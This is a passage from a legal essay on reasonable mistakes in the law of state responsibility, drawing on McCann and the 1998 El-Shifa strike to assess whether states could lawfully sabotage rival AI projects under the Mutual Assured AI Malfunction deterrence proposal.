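CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, an entry in a guide to cyber law, applies the same strict view to a state that blames the wrong country for a cyberattack.

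The second argument is the weakest. Defenders of reasonable mistakes can say that self-defence itself covers such mistakes, as it does in most American criminal law, so they need not treat mistake as a seventh defence. Regojo Montero thinks that a rule with no room for mistakes burdens states too heavily, because some errors will happen despite extreme care.

The European Court of Human Rights allows for reasonable mistakes when state agents kill. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot three IRA members whom they wrongly believed to be about to detonate a bomb. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed this for good reasons. But it held by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, because the authorities had planned the operation badly and given the soldiers false information.

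When a state claims a reasonable mistake, a court should look at the whole organisation that produced the belief. A pilot who bombs a data centre might reasonably trust her briefing even though the analysts who wrote it had ignored a test showing that the run was safe. Similarly, the missile crew in Iran thought they were firing at a missile, but Canadian investigators concluded that someone had failed to align the unit's equipment and that the authorities should have closed the airspace. The crew had not fired on nine flights that left the airport earlier.

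Regojo Montero would hold the state responsible but let it pay less if its mistake was reasonable. That would make the victims bear part of the cost of an error they did not cause. It would be better for reasonableness to reduce the state's blame but not the compensation it owes, as in German police law on bystanders. *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility* criticizes the Commission's Articles for not distinguishing justifications from excuses, which makes this kind of result harder to express.

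The case for reducing compensation is stronger when the victim caused the mistake. Article 39 of the Commission's Articles takes into account the injured state's wilful or negligent contribution to the damage. A state that bluffed about having a dangerous AI project, hoping to intimidate its rivals, could therefore expect less compensation if one of them believed it.

### The factory in Khartoum

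The American attack on the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan may be the closest precedent for destroying a foreign facility on a mistaken estimate. On 20 August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, cruise missiles destroyed the factory and killed a night watchman. American officials said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to the production of nerve gas. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA agent collected near the factory, in which a laboratory found EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

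The case soon looked much weaker. The factory made medicines, and American officials had not known that a businessman called Salah Idris had bought it a few months earlier. A chemist hired by Idris's lawyers found no trace of EMPTA in samples from the site. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. The officials responsible stood by their decision. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, asked what people would have said if the United States had spared the factory and terrorists had then released nerve gas in the New York subway.

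Berger's question is fair, because even a modest chance of such an attack might outweigh the loss of a factory. But it doesn't show that the evidence supported even a modest chance, or that officials had no time to collect a second sample. It also leaves out the people who depended on the factory's medicines.

No court decided whether the officials were mistaken. The United States told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. Sudan asked for a UN investigation, but the Council never ordered one. The factory's owners sued in the United States for $50 million, and in 2004 the Federal Circuit refused to consider whether the president was right to treat the factory as enemy property. In 2010 another federal appeal court rejected their remaining claims, including one for defamation, ruling that judges could not review the decision to attack a foreign target.

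The Federal Circuit, which declined to decide whether a factory in Khartoum had any connection to nerve gas, also decided *TrinCo*. In that case, it held that the government must prove there was an emergency to avoid paying a Californian company for the trees it burned.

### Threats to sabotage rivals' AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project for fear that the state would succeed or lose control of its AI. Each state would know this and so hold back. The proposal includes clear communication about how a conflict could escalate, and inspections to reassure rivals.

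Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, argued that the threshold for acting is much vaguer than a nuclear attack, and that sabotage might not stop a project for long. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that a rival can count chips and data centres but may miss an advance in algorithms. A state could therefore ignore a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. The proposal relies on spies, who could supply some of the missing evidence, but their evidence may be unreliable, as it was when an agent supplied the soil sample from Khartoum.

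A state that attacked a harmless project would find the attack hard to justify under existing law. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, notes that a growing number of states treat cyber operations as force if their effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. He would include operations that delete data or stop networks from working. Most commentators think force is unlawful only if the state intended it, but a state that attacks a training run it wrongly thinks is dangerous still intends to hit that run. The intent requirement could matter if the sabotage accidentally spread to a hospital in a third country, though Buchan would hold the state responsible even then.

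Self-defence fits badly, because training a model is not an armed attack, and an accident that threatened everyone would not be an attack by the other state. Necessity better fits the fear of an accident, but Article 26 rules it out for breaches of the most fundamental norms, including the ban on aggression. Countermeasures must not involve force, and are available only if the target has broken an obligation. A state might claim that its rival had failed in its duty to prevent serious harm across borders, but it would do so at its own risk. The Charter also bans threats of force that would be unlawful if carried out, so even announcing the policy could be unlawful.

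It is just as uncertain who would judge the mistake. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. Both can veto Security Council resolutions. The data centre's owners could sue in the attacking state's courts, but courts that followed the *El-Shifa* decisions would not examine the evidence.

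In practice, the state whose project was attacked would be the first to judge the attack. It might know that its run was harmless and suspect that the attacker knew this too. Suppose, as in the engineer's case, that a catastrophe would lose 1,000 units and a shutdown 20, but that sabotage also has a 5% chance of starting a war that would lose 2,000. The expected loss from sabotage rises from 20 units to 120. A state would then need to put the chance of catastrophe above 12%, rather than 2%, before sabotage made sense, and a sound estimate of 10% would no longer be enough.

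An agreement made in advance could reduce both the mistakes and disputes about them. Rival states could define which projects they regard as threatening, admit inspectors, and promise to compensate anyone whose project they stopped without good reason. The inspectors would provide evidence that neither side had produced alone, and developers would know what to avoid, as Bolinger's theory of fair warning requires. But states would have to let foreigners examine their most valuable secrets, and a state that trusted its rivals that much would have less need to threaten them.
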